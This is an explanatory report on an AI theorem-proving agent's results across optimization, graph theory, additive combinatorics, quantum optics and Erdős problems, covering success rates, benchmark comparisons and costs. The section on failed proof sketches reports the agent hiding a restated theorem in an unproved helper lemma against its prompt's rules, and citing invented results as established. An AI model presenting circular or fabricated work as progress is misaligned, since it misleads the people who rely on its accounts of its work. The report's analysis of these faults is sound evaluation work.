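The second stage compares each move with the one before. Writing the update rule for two consecutive steps and eliminating $G(z_t)$ gives

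$$
d_{t+1}=\lambda_t d_t-\alpha_{t+1}\bigl(G(z_{t+1})-G(z_t)\bigr)+\varepsilon_t(z_0-z_t),
$$

where $\lambda_t$ is slightly less than 1 for large t and $\varepsilon_t$ is tiny. Both depend only on the schedule. Because f is convex-concave, the change in G never points against the move $d_t$, so subtracting it can lengthen the next move only slightly. The limit L controls how much. Together these facts give the recurrence

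$$
\|d_{t+1}\|\le\left(1-\frac{9}{8(t+1+\gamma)}\right)\|d_t\|+\frac{\gamma D}{(t+\gamma)^2}.
$$

By induction, the length of the move at step t is at most E/(t + γ), where E = 12γD. The fraction 9/8 matters because it is greater than 1; if it were exactly 1, the recurrence would allow an extra factor of log t.

For the last stage, solve the update rule for the gradient:

$$
G(z_t)=\frac{\beta_t}{\alpha_t}(z_0-z_t)-\frac{1}{\alpha_t}d_t .
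$$

With this schedule, $\beta_t/\alpha_t$ = γL/√(t + γ) and $1/\alpha_t$ = L√(t + γ). The first term therefore has length at most γLD/√(t + γ), and the second at most LE/√(t + γ). Adding these two bounds and squaring the sum gives the bound C/t.

Ryu and colleagues had instead started from a differential equation that describes a point moving along a smooth curve, and showed that the squared gradient falls like 1/s², where s is elapsed time. They then adapted the argument to separate steps, which required accounting for errors at each step. With steps of size 1/√t, the time elapsed after t steps is about 2√t, so the 1/s² rate already suggests a rate of 1/t. The argument for the smooth curve also begins by bounding the point's speed, and the length of $d_t$ is the step-by-step counterpart of that speed. So I would describe the agent's proof as a more careful version of a similar idea, at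 the one value of p that the earlier theorem excluded.

### A claim of priority

The result may also have been proved earlier. *A Unifying View of Anchoring via Operator-Side Tikhonov Regularization* (Chen, 2026) proves the same rate for the same update rule. According to Chen, the result first appeared in Chen's 2025 dissertation, and Surina and colleagues later found it independently. Chen's method also treats anchoring as a penalty that gradually disappears, and it leads to the same kind of recurrence, with one factor for progress and one term for the change in the penalty.

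If Chen's account is right, the question was no longer open when the agent answered it. The dissertation was evidently not well known, since Cai and Zheng, who had published on closely related methods, credited the improved rate to Surina and colleagues.

### Constraints and regularizers

Cai and Zheng's extension is dated 15 April 2026, the same month as the prose proof. It covers problems where x and y must stay within convex sets, such as probabilities that add up to 1, or where the function includes certain terms without a gradient. Ryu and colleagues had named this as future work. With constraints, the method takes an anchored step and then moves to the nearest allowed point.

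The schedule and the rate are unchanged. Cai and Zheng replace the gradient with a similar quantity that takes the constraints into account, because the gradient need not be 0 at a solution on the boundary. Most of the proof carries over with an extra vector for the effect of the constraints at each step.

The bound also has an explicit constant. For γ = 2, the gradient length after T steps is at most about 223LH/√(T + 1). In a problem without constraints, the gradient length is at most LH at the start, and the bound only falls below LH after about 50,000 steps. The example above does far better than the bound, which suggests that the constant is much larger than necessary.

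### How the rate compares with other methods

Other methods had matched or beaten this rate years earlier. The extragradient method, from 1976, takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses it to move from the original point. For f = xy, starting at (1, 0) with a step size of 0.5, the trial step goes to (1, 0.5) and the real step goes to (0.75, 0.5), which is closer to the solution. Optimistic methods save work by reusing the gradient from the previous trial point.

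Combining either idea with an anchor gives a much faster rate. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, achieved 1/t² with their extra anchored gradient method and proved that this order is the best possible. Lee and Kim (2021), in *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, reached the same rate for a wider class of problems, some of which are not convex-concave.

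| Method | New gradients per step | Squared gradient at the last point |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | 1 | can grow |
| Anchored, Ryu and colleagues | 1 | $1/t^{2-2p}$, with p > 1/2 |
| Anchored, the agent's schedule | 1 | 1/t |
| Optimistic | 1 | 1/t |
| Extragradient | 2 | 1/t |
| Anchored extragradient | 2 | 1/t² |
| Anchored optimistic | 1 | 1/t² |

The gap between 1/t and 1/t² is large in practice. For f = xy, the agent's schedule with γ = 2 needs about 40,000 steps to reduce the squared gradient to 0.0001. The anchored optimistic method of Sohrabi and colleagues is guaranteed to reduce the squared gradient to that level in about 1,600 steps. Both methods compute one new gradient per step.

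The improvement on the 2019 bound is much smaller. With p = 0.51, that bound was already $1/t^{0.98}$, which differs from 1/t by a factor of only about 1.3 after a million steps, ignoring constants. The new theorem is mainly of theoretical interest. It shows that an anchor alone achieves the same rate as a trial step alone.

Anchoring is more appealing in practice when gradients are noisy, as they are in most machine learning, where each gradient is computed from a small sample of the data. Noise can stop the standard extragradient and optimistic methods from converging even on problems like xy. Ryu and colleagues proved in 2019 that a version of their anchored method still converges with noise, but gave no rate. Sohrabi and colleagues have now proved a rate of 1/√t for the squared gradient. Their method for noisy problems moves part of the way back to the start, then takes a single gradient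 step from there, which is very close to the rule the agent analysed. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, Zheng, Li and So (2026) obtain the same rate for unconstrained problems by adding a small penalty to the extragradient method.

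## Work with mathematicians on graphs, quadratic functions and quantum optics

The division of work differed between projects. In the optimization work, people fixed the form of the algorithm and the agent supplied the schedule and the proof. In graph theory, two other programs supplied the questions or the main idea. In additive combinatorics, a mathematician corrected the question and a numerical search found the answer before the agent proved it. In quantum optics, physicists translated a Lean proof back into the language of physics.

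### Graffiti's conjecture about leaves

Graffiti is a program that generates conjectures about graphs. One of its conjectures, which Tsoukalas and colleagues date to 1996, concerns spanning trees. A spanning tree of a connected graph is a set of its edges that links all the vertices without forming a cycle. Its leaves are the vertices with only one edge in the set.

The local independence number of a vertex is the size of the largest set of its neighbours in which no two are adjacent. Let ℓ be the average of this number over all vertices, and L the largest number of leaves in any spanning tree. The agent proved that

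$$
L\ge 2(\ell-1).
$$

In a cycle of four or more vertices, the two neighbours of each vertex are not adjacent, so ℓ = 2 and the bound is 2. Every spanning tree of a cycle is a path with two leaves, so the bound can't be improved in general.

The paper's main text describes the theorem with a maximum over the vertices, but the supplement has an average. With a maximum, the inequality would be false for a star with three leaves, where the centre has local independence number 3, so the bound would be 4.

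In the proof, A(v) is a largest set of pairwise non-adjacent neighbours of the vertex v, and c(v) is the number of vertices u whose set A(u) contains v. The average of c(v) is also ℓ, so it is enough to show that this average is at most μ = L/2 + 1.

If u and v are adjacent vertices, no set A(w) contains both, and only neighbours of u or v can have sets containing either. So c(u) + c(v) is at most the number of vertices adjacent to u or v. The edge uv, with all the other neighbours of u and v attached as leaves, forms a tree that extends to a spanning tree with at least as many leaves, so this number is at most L + 2. Therefore c(u) + c(v) ≤ 2μ for every edge uv.

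If all vertices have the same degree, averaging over the edges finishes the proof. Otherwise, vertices with c above μ, called heavy, could outnumber their neighbours. The other vertices are called light. No two heavy vertices are adjacent, and each has more than μ neighbours, since c(v) can't exceed the degree of v. A light vertex v has fewer than μ heavy neighbours. If u is one of them, the neighbours of u are all light, so they don't overlap with the heavy neighbours of v. The two groups have at most 2μ vertices in total, and more than μ of these are neighbours of u, which leaves fewer than μ heavy neighbours of v.

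Each heavy vertex u now passes (μ − c(v))/d(u) to each neighbour v, where d(u) is the degree of u. Because μ − c(v) is at least c(u) − μ, this removes all of u's excess. A light vertex v receives fewer than μ such amounts, each less than (μ − c(v))/μ, so it stays at or below μ. The total of c is unchanged, so its average is at most μ.

The program Graffiti generated the conjecture, the agent proved it, and people wrote a readable version of the proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues see an opportunity to link the two kinds of program, so that one proposes conjectures and the other tries to prove them.

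### Reconstructing a bipartite graph

The graph reconstruction conjecture is far better known. A card of a graph is an unlabeled drawing of what remains after deleting one vertex and all its edges, and the cards for all the vertices form the graph's deck. The conjecture is that every graph with at least three vertices can be reconstructed from its deck. *Shuffling the Deck*, a survey from April 2026, lists it as open. Mathematicians have proved it for trees and several other classes, and a computer check covers all graphs with up to 13 vertices. Almost every graph can be recovered from just three cards, so the difficulty lies with exceptional graphs.

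The collaboration began with AlphaEvolve and bipartite graphs, whose vertices form two sets with edges only between the sets. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve took about two days to produce an algorithm that correctly rebuilt all 1,420 test graphs. The algorithm sorts vertices by type, meaning a vertex's degree and the list of its neighbours' degrees. These experiments helped the team formulate two bipartite variants of the conjecture and a statement about a full reconstruction algorithm. The agent proved one of the variants.

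The theorem uses slightly different cards. Each card keeps the chosen vertex but erases its edges, and shows which side every vertex is on. If two bipartite graphs with the same sides have the same deck, they are the same graph up to relabelling, provided that one of them stays connected after the removal of any vertex and has no two vertices of the same type.

The proof recovers the graph in four steps:

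1. Each edge is missing from exactly two cards, so adding up the edges on all n cards counts every edge n − 2 times. This gives the total number of edges. Subtracting the edges on a card gives the degree of its chosen vertex.
2. Erasing a vertex's edges lowers the degree of each neighbour by 1 and leaves the other vertices alone. Comparing the degrees before and after gives the neighbours' degrees, and so the vertex's type.
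3. A similar comparison of types gives the types of its neighbours.
4. Since no two vertices share a type, a list of neighbouring types is a list of neighbours.

The connectivity condition is a mild restriction. The proof uses it only to ensure that every vertex has at least two neighbours, so that the chosen vertex is the only isolated one on its card. The condition on types is much stronger. It excludes every graph with a symmetry that moves a vertex, and every graph whose vertices all have the same degree, such as the corners and edges of a cube. Yet the cube is easy to reconstruct, because any card has one isolated vertex and three vertices with a missing edge, and joining the isolated vertex to the other three restores the cube.

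So the theorem solves the cases in which local information already identifies every vertex. It leaves even the bipartite version of the conjecture open and does not cover graphs that aren't bipartite. The agent did not prove the statement about the full algorithm.

### Green's problem 57

The number theorist Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems. Problem 57 asks whether two spaces of functions on a finite abelian group G are the same. The larger space, Φ(G), consists of weighted averages of functions of the form

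$$
\varphi(g)=\operatorname*{average}_{x_1+x_2+x_3=g} f_1(x_2,x_3)\,f_2(x_1,x_3)\,f_3(x_1,x_2),
$$

where the values of f₁, f₂ and f₃ have size at most 1. In the smaller space, Φ′(G), f₃ may depend only on the sum x₁ + x₂. Both spaces include quadratic examples, such as the functions that go round the unit circle at a rate given by g².

The agent first solved a version with real-valued functions on its own. Green then told the team that the problem was meant for complex-valued functions, and the agent could not immediately solve that version. A numerical search suggested that the spaces already differ for the group of remainders 0, 1 and 2 under addition modulo 3. The team put this candidate into Lean, and the agent proved that the spaces do differ.

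The counterexample gives each function φ a score, which is the real part of the sum of its three values multiplied by −1, −3 and 3 respectively. According to the entry in Formal Conjectures, the agent proved that some function in Φ scores higher than 183095/30000, about 6.103, and that no function in Φ′ does, so the two spaces differ.

A single example is enough to prove the first half of that claim. The second half covers infinitely many functions, and a search with rounded decimals can't rule them all out, so it needed a proof, which the agent supplied. But the search had already found the answer, and Green's correction had ensured that it answered the right question. Moritz Firsching and Bogdan Georgiev have announced a paper on the result, titled *A strict separation between two notions of quadratically structured functions*.

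### Coloured graphs and entangled photons

The quantum optics problems came from the physicist Mario Krenn. They concern Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger (GHZ) states, in which N photons are entangled so that they all give the same result when measured. With D possible results, or modes, the state is an equal combination of "all photons in mode 0", "all in mode 1" and so on. Experimenters have made such states with three modes for three and four photons. In 2017, Krenn asked how many photons and modes are possible with ordinary equipment, which produces photons in pairs at random.

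The question translates into one about graphs:

| In the graph | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| Vertex | Path leading to a detector |
| Edge | Photon pair created in two paths |
| Colour at each end of an edge | Mode of that photon |
| Complex weight of an edge | Amplitude of that pair |
| Perfect matching | A way for every detector to receive exactly one photon |

A perfect matching is a set of edges that covers every vertex exactly once. It gives each vertex a colour, and its amplitude is the product of its edge weights. If several matchings give the same colouring, their amplitudes add up and may cancel. For a GHZ state, the total amplitude must be 1 for every colouring with a single colour and 0 for all others.

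With two colours, this is easy for any even N. A cycle with alternating red and blue edges has two perfect matchings, one all red and one all blue. With four vertices, three colours also work, because the six possible edges split into three perfect matchings, and each can have its own colour. For larger graphs, three such matchings always create unwanted matchings of mixed colour. The hope was that negative or complex weights could cancel these, but Krenn and others conjectured that they can't.

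In May 2026 Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that the agent had settled several cases, including N = D = 4, 6 and 10. A computer algebra calculation had already settled the case N = D = 4 in 2023 by showing that four photons allow at most three modes. The case N = D = 10 involves ten billion equations in 4,500 unknown weights, so a proof had to avoid solving them.

The paper they announced, *A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger States* (Krenn, Firsching and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It proves that no suitable graph exists for any even N ≥ 4 when D is at least N. The agent's Lean theorem covers D = N. The extension to more colours is short, because deleting every edge that carries a given colour would turn a graph for D colours into one for D − 1.

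### Three partners and four colours

The proof for N = D = 4 contains the whole idea. Suppose that a suitable graph exists. Choose a number $\lambda_r(j)$ for each vertex r and colour j, with $\lambda_1(j)=1$ for every colour. Multiply the amplitude of each colouring by the numbers for its four colours, and add up the results. In a GHZ state only the single-coloured terms remain, so the total is

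$$
\sum_{j}\lambda_2(j)\,\lambda_3(j)\,\lambda_4(j).
$$

The matchings give another way to calculate the same total. Each matching gives vertex 1 one partner r, which is 2, 3 or 4. Let $A_{rj}$ be the combined weight of all edges from vertex 1 to r that have colour j at r. The matchings with partner r then contribute a multiple of $\sum_j A_{rj}\lambda_r(j)$. If the numbers λ make this sum 0 for all three partners but leave the GHZ total nonzero, the two calculations contradict each other.

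Krenn and colleagues give an example in which the rows of A, one for each partner, are (1, 1, 2, 0), (1, 1, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 4, 5). The choices

$$
\lambda_2=(2,0,-1,0),\qquad \lambda_3=(3,0,0,-1),\qquad \lambda_4=(1,-1,0,0)
$$

make all three sums 0. Only the first colour has a nonzero number in all three lists, so the GHZ total is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. Each list balances the first colour against a different second colour. If all three used (1, −1, 0, 0), the total would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the argument would fail.

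In general, a colour can serve as the first one unless some row has its only nonzero entry in that colour's column. Three rows can rule out at most three colours, so at least one of the four is always left. If some colour's column is all zeros, it is enough to put 1 on that colour and 0 on the others. Otherwise, the second colours can always be chosen so that they are not all the same. The same argument works for larger N, with N − 1 possible partners and N colours.

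With four photons and three colours, the three partners can rule out all three colours, as they do in the graph that produces a GHZ state.

Krenn and colleagues also interpreted the numbers λ as settings for measurements on the photons. These settings make every possible partner's contribution cancel, so a pair-based experiment can never produce a certain combination of detections that a true GHZ state would sometimes produce. The human contributions to the proof were this interpretation, the original translation into graphs and the extension beyond D = N.

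Stronger results soon followed the agent's proof, which Krenn and colleagues date to April 2026. In July Kenta Kitamura, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the limit to N − 2 colours for N ≥ 6. In September Rishi Rajasekaran used Codex and Claude to prove the whole conjecture in Lean, lowering the limit to two colours for six or more photons. Rajasekaran's proof uses a related idea, but Krenn and colleagues knew of nobody who had understood it yet.

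The limits apply to pair sources without extra photons. Krenn and colleagues asked what is possible with sources that emit three or more photons at once. *Unbounded GHZ dimension from fixed-order multiphoton sources* (2026), from the same month, reports that such sources can reach unbounded dimension.

### The use of unfinished sketches

Tsoukalas and colleagues say that failed attempts also improved their collaborators' understanding of a problem. An expert can focus on the gaps in a proof sketch because Lean has already checked the rest.

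Their example is the full reconstruction algorithm for bipartite graphs. The agent didn't prove that the algorithm works, but its sketches clarified the structure of the problem and led the team to simpler versions of the conjectures that AlphaEvolve had suggested. This is believable, because a failed formal proof often shows which hypothesis is missing or which definition is awkward. But the paper doesn't include the sketches or the simpler conjectures, so a reader can't judge how much they helped. The favourable opinion also comes from the project's collaborators, some of whom, like Gergely Bérczi, are co-authors.

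A sketch's usefulness depends on how hard its gaps are to fill. A gap that splits into easier lemmas, as in the run on problem 125, is a good place to continue. If a gap is as hard as the original theorem, the checked lines around it save an expert very little work. For the complex version of Green's problem, the way forward came from a numerical search, and the paper credits no sketch with suggesting it.

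## Why the agent failed on 344 of 353 Erdős statements

The full-featured agent proved 9 of 353 Lean statements, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 include separate parts of the same problem, as well as variants of different strengths from the commentary on Bloom's site.

Tsoukalas and colleagues took every Erdős statement that was in Formal Conjectures in early February 2026, so the set depended on what contributors had already put into Lean. The team acknowledges that this favours problems that are easy to formalize, but such problems can still be very hard to solve. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, for example, is that 4/n is a sum of three different fractions with numerator 1 for every whole number n > 2, as in 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. It takes only a few lines to state in Lean and was still open in August 2026. The repository's maintainers also report a bias towards famous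 conjectures, which probably made the set harder.

The nine proved statements belong to seven problems. Problems 12 and 741 each contribute two parts, and the answer to 12(ii) implies the answer to 12(i). The statements for problems 26 and 138 are variants. Stricter counting lowers the rate:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 353 |
|---|---|---|
| A proved statement | 9 | 2.5% |
| A proved statement, counting problem 12 once | 8 | 2.3% |
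| A problem with at least one proved statement | 7 | 2.0% |
| A problem that Adamczewski and Bloom call unambiguously resolved | 4 | 1.1% |

The last two percentages are somewhat too low because each is a number of problems divided by a number of statements, and the 353 statements cover fewer than 353 problems.

Adamczewski and Bloom's four are problems 26, 125, 152 and 846. Bloom's site also marks 741 as solved, although the lower-density version of part (i) remains open. Two of the four are debatable. The agent settled a variant of problem 26 that Erdős did not pose, and Ruzsa had already answered the original question. The answer to 846 follows from a 2023 theorem. That leaves 125, 152 and, with its amended wording, 741 as whole problems posed by Erdős with no known earlier answer.

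### What the failed proof sketches contained

Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the proof sketches with the highest Elo ratings from a random sample of the failed problems and found two recurring faults.

Often the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma, which restated the target theorem in a slightly different form, and had left that lemma unproved. In a made-up attempt at the Erdős–Straus conjecture, the lemma could look like this:

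```lean
lemma key (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
      4 * x * y * z = n * (y * z + x * z + x * y) := by
  sorry
```

The equation is 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z with both sides multiplied by nxyz. Lean would accept the routine algebra that derives the conjecture from this lemma. The only gap left in the sketch would be the lemma, which restates the conjecture.

The agent's prompt forbids covering several steps of reasoning with one `sorry`, but Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the agent still did so. One likely reason is that a sketch has to compile at the end of an episode. If Gemini doesn't know how to prove the theorem, it has to leave the hard part in a `sorry`, and splitting that part into easier pieces already requires part of the solution.

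The raters should have penalized these sketches too, since their prompt also lists circular reasoning as a critical flaw, but they rated these sketches highest. Either Gemini 3.0 Flash failed to recognize the restated theorem, which would call for better raters, or the competing sketches were no better, which would call for a better prover. The paper gives no evidence to decide between these explanations.

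The agent's other fault was citing results that do not exist. For several problems, its best sketches relied on unproved lemmas that it described as established results, and Tsoukalas and colleagues found that these had been invented. A reader might have accepted such a citation in a prose proof, but in Lean the invented theorem is still a `sorry`, so the system does not count the proof as finished. The 344 failures used computing time, but no expert had to find the error in a false proof, as the graders of Aletheia's answers did 137 times.

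Tsoukalas and colleagues do not say how many sketches they examined or how many had each fault. They also looked only at top-rated sketches, so other faults may be more common among the rest.

### Bad luck, missing library results and missing ideas

Some of the failures were probably bad luck. The search stopped after 3,000 episodes without a proof, which allowed at most 270,000 edits and 15,000 AlphaProof queries per statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran the full-featured agent ten more times on each of the nine statements it had solved, with a limit of 48 hours. It proved problem 125 five times and problem 152 only once. If the agent has a 10% chance of proving a statement, a single run will usually fail, so a second run on all 344 would probably have solved a few more.

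Gaps in Lean's library, Mathlib, are another possible cause. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that the agent did best in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib is mature and problems often split into manageable pieces. Elsewhere, missing theorems can make a formal proof much longer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the prose proof could cite a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalized. However, most Erdős problems are in the fields that Mathlib covers best, so gaps in the library probably explain fewer of these failures than they would in other fields.

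Results on two other test sets suggest that the agent mostly lacked ideas. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures tried a development version of AlphaProof Nexus on 100 statements that were not open, and it proved 66. Fifty of the 100 were research results with known proofs, and the rest were textbook theorems and basic checks of definitions, so the agent proved at least 16 of the research results. With a modest budget, AlphaProof Nexus proved none of another 100 statements, all of them open. The agent can therefore often write a Lean proof when a known argument exists, perhaps partly because it saw the argument in training.

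Tsoukalas and colleagues write that most Erdős problems remain out of the agent's reach, and that problems requiring extensive new theory are even further away. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They measured the success rate and described faults in a sample of sketches, without sorting the 344 failures by field, by missing library results or by the kind of idea a proof would need. They leave the study of the agent's limits to future work.

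### FrontierMath Erdős, a harder selection

According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős problems have become a popular test for AI partly because most of them are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which language models handle better than other areas of mathematics. They also range from easy to very hard, which suits a technology whose abilities are uneven. Finally, Bloom's site collects them in one place. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman told the magazine that they had been scattered over more than 1,000 papers, and that AI companies realized they could use the site as a benchmark.

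The range of difficulty makes a success rate hard to interpret, because a few easy problems can account for all the successes. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to exclude easy problems from FrontierMath Erdős, their benchmark of 68 open statements. Bloom included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. When a problem contained several questions, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

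Problem 138 shows the difference between the two sets. The agent settled a variant about the differences between consecutive van der Waerden numbers, while the benchmark contains the main question, for which Erdős offered $500.

Each of five models had one attempt at each of the 68 statements, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

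One of Astra's two results, on problem 126, concerns sets of n positive whole numbers and the primes that divide at least one sum of two different elements of such a set. Astra proved that the smallest possible number of these primes grows faster than log n.

The other, on problem 74, concerns colouring the vertices of an infinite graph so that adjacent vertices have different colours. Suppose that, for every n, any part of the graph with n vertices needs only two colours after deleting at most f(n) edges. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that the whole graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) tended to infinity. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if f grows slowly enough.

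Astra also disproved the conjecture in problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. The problem concerns sets of n positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Powers of 2, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest element is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest element is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The disproof cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it in the score. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved 5 of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000 including the failures.

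### Why 2.5% and 3% are not comparable

The two success rates are almost the same, but the experiments behind them were very different:

| | AlphaProof Nexus | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 353 | 68 |
| Selection | Everything available in Lean | Bloom's choice for interest and difficulty |
| Variants and separate parts | Included | Mostly one statement per problem |
| Limit for each statement | 3,000 episodes | $300 and 72 hours |
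| Model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with AlphaProof | GPT-6 Astra, pre-release |
| Solved | 9 | 2 |

The benchmark score is also imprecise because it is based on only two successes. If problem 1 had cost $106 less, the score would have been 4%.

Indirect evidence shows how much harder Bloom's selection is. Formal Conjectures supplied 50 of the 68 statements. The agent must have failed on any of these that were already in the collection in February, because all 68 were still open in August. The agent had also settled 9% of the sequence conjectures in OEIS Open. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had each settled more than 40% of a random sample of those conjectures, but neither model solved any of Bloom's 68. Solving 3% of Bloom's 68 is therefore a much stronger result than solving 2.5% of the 353.

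Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom name 90 (the unit-distance conjecture), 146 and 183 as the most notable problems AI has solved. The agent solved none of these three.

### Successes without the number of attempts

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that most evidence about AI and research mathematics does not come from controlled experiments. Developers announce successes but not failures. They often leave out how many attempts they made, how much people helped, how much computing power they used and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

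In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but it did not disclose how many.

The AlphaProof Nexus paper answers Tao's main criticism for the Erdős problems and the sequence conjectures, because Tsoukalas and colleagues fixed each set of statements before the run and reported how many the agent solved. In algebraic geometry, they report two successes on four open problems. But for graph theory, optimization and quantum optics, they describe successes without saying how many other questions the agent tried, so the criticism still applies.

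The paper does fairly well on Tao's other points. It prints the basic agent's prompt in full and the main parts of the other agents' prompts. Nobody guided the agent during the Erdős runs, although people corrected the wording of problems 125 and 741(i) after its first proofs. The paper gives the cost of the successes, but no total that includes the failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues also disclose the earlier work that bears on problems 12 and 846.

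OpenAI has since become more open about its attempts. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the large release of proofs on 6 October, it promised statistics on the problems its model had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that there were results for 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems it tried. It published the prompts for only ten of the results.

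Tao's example of a controlled test is the second round of First Proof, which used ten research problems that their contributors had solved but never posted solutions to. At least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten. These problems were certain to have solutions, and the known proofs were short, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Like the benchmark's 3%, this 70% is therefore not comparable with the agent's 2.5%.

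### Later progress on the unsolved statements

There is no published count of how many of the 344 statements have since been solved, but two related sets give some idea.

AlphaProof Nexus scored zero on a set of 100 open statements from Formal Conjectures that covers many areas of mathematics, not just Erdős problems. By autumn 2026 the maintainers had reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved. Thirteen have formal proofs, and one follows from a newly resolved conjecture. The other three already had answers in the literature that no one had noticed. If 3% of the Erdős statements were mislabelled in the same way, about ten of the 353 already had a published answer when the agent tried them.

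The other is FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 statements chosen for their difficulty, most of them from the same collection as the 353. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark lists 17 of the 68, a quarter, as solved by 29 October, less than two months after the announcement. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Many of the 344 statements the agent failed on have therefore probably been solved by now, although the share could be lower among obscure problems, which attract less attention.

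The pace has been similar outside Erdős's problems. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The agent's 2.5% success rate therefore describes one system in early 2026 and is already a poor guide to what AI can do with such problems. Longer searches do not seem to be the main reason for the change, since OpenAI says its October results each took, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

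## What a proof cost, and which parts of the agent mattered

Tsoukalas and colleagues estimate that an Erdős proof cost a few hundred dollars in calls to Gemini during successful runs. They counted the tokens (pieces of words) that the proving and rating models read and wrote, and multiplied the counts by Google's list prices.

Those prices depend on the kind of token. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026), a Meta study of simple proving agents, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 per million tokens of new input and $12 per million tokens of output, which includes the model's reasoning. Input the service has stored from an earlier call costs $0.20 per million. A call that rereads 100,000 stored tokens, takes in 5,000 new ones and writes 10,000 therefore costs 15 cents, including 12 cents for the output. An agent could make about 2,000 such calls for $300.

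The figure leaves out AlphaProof, which ran on Google's own chips. Tsoukalas and colleagues estimate that it used about 27.5 chip-hours per problem, worth $60. They also priced every call at the rate for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. Longer prompts cost twice as much for input and 50% more for output, so the figure is too low for any run that used them.

The costs come from repeated runs on the nine statements that the agent had already proved. The largest expense they leave out is therefore the search for which problems the agent could prove.

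### The other 344 statements

The full-featured agent tried 353 statements and proved nine, or one in about 39. If every run had cost $300, each success would have cost about $11,800, or $14,100 with AlphaProof. These figures are only illustrative, because Tsoukalas and colleagues have not published what the failed runs cost. They call the search for tractable problems "a significant computational investment". The failed runs may well have cost more than $300 each, since they continued to the limit of 3,000 episodes, while successful runs stopped when they found a proof.

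A fixed spending limit makes this kind of calculation much easier. In FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom allowed $300 for each of 68 problems, so GPT-6 Astra's main run cost at most about $20,400, or $10,200 for each of its two successes, counting the failures.

Even for a single solvable statement, an average over successful runs can mislead. Suppose an agent proves a statement in one run out of ten, and a successful run costs $200 while a failed run costs $500. The average cost per successful run is $200, but the expected cost of getting a proof, including failed runs, is about $4,700. Similarly, the full-featured agent proved Problem 152 in only one of ten later runs, so its reported cost for that problem comes from one run and excludes the nine failures.

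### Four agents on nine statements

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran all four versions of the system on the nine statements to find out which parts mattered. Agent A is the basic loop of Gemini and the Lean compiler. Agent B adds AlphaProof to that loop, C instead adds the shared database of proof sketches, and D adds both.

Agents C and D made ten attempts at each statement, with ten provers working together in each attempt. The provers in A and B share nothing, so the team ran 100 of them separately and grouped the runs afterwards. A group of ten succeeded if any of its runs found a proof, and its cost was the total all ten had spent up to that moment. The team also used groups of one, three or six runs to measure how much each extra prover added.

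The table gives success rates for groups of ten attempts by agents A and B, and for single attempts by C and D. The costs in the last column are approximate because the paper shows them only in charts.

| Statement | A | B | C | D | Mean cost of a success, up to about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | $600 |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | $400 |
| 26 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | $250 |
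| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% | $600 |
| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | $350 |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% | $1,000 |
| 741(i) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | $300 |
| 741(ii) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | $23 |
| 846 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | $300 |

Agent A proved all nine statements, and it proved seven of them in every group of ten. Its average success rate across the nine was 88%, compared with 80% for D. Tsoukalas and colleagues call this result surprising.

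Agent D was two to five times cheaper than A and B on problems 125 and 138, and much faster. On most of the others it cost about twice as much as they did. Counting AlphaProof's $60 does not change these comparisons beyond the margin of error. Costs varied widely between runs of the same agent on the same problem. A few successful runs cost more than $1,500, and the slowest took around 40 of the 48 hours allowed.

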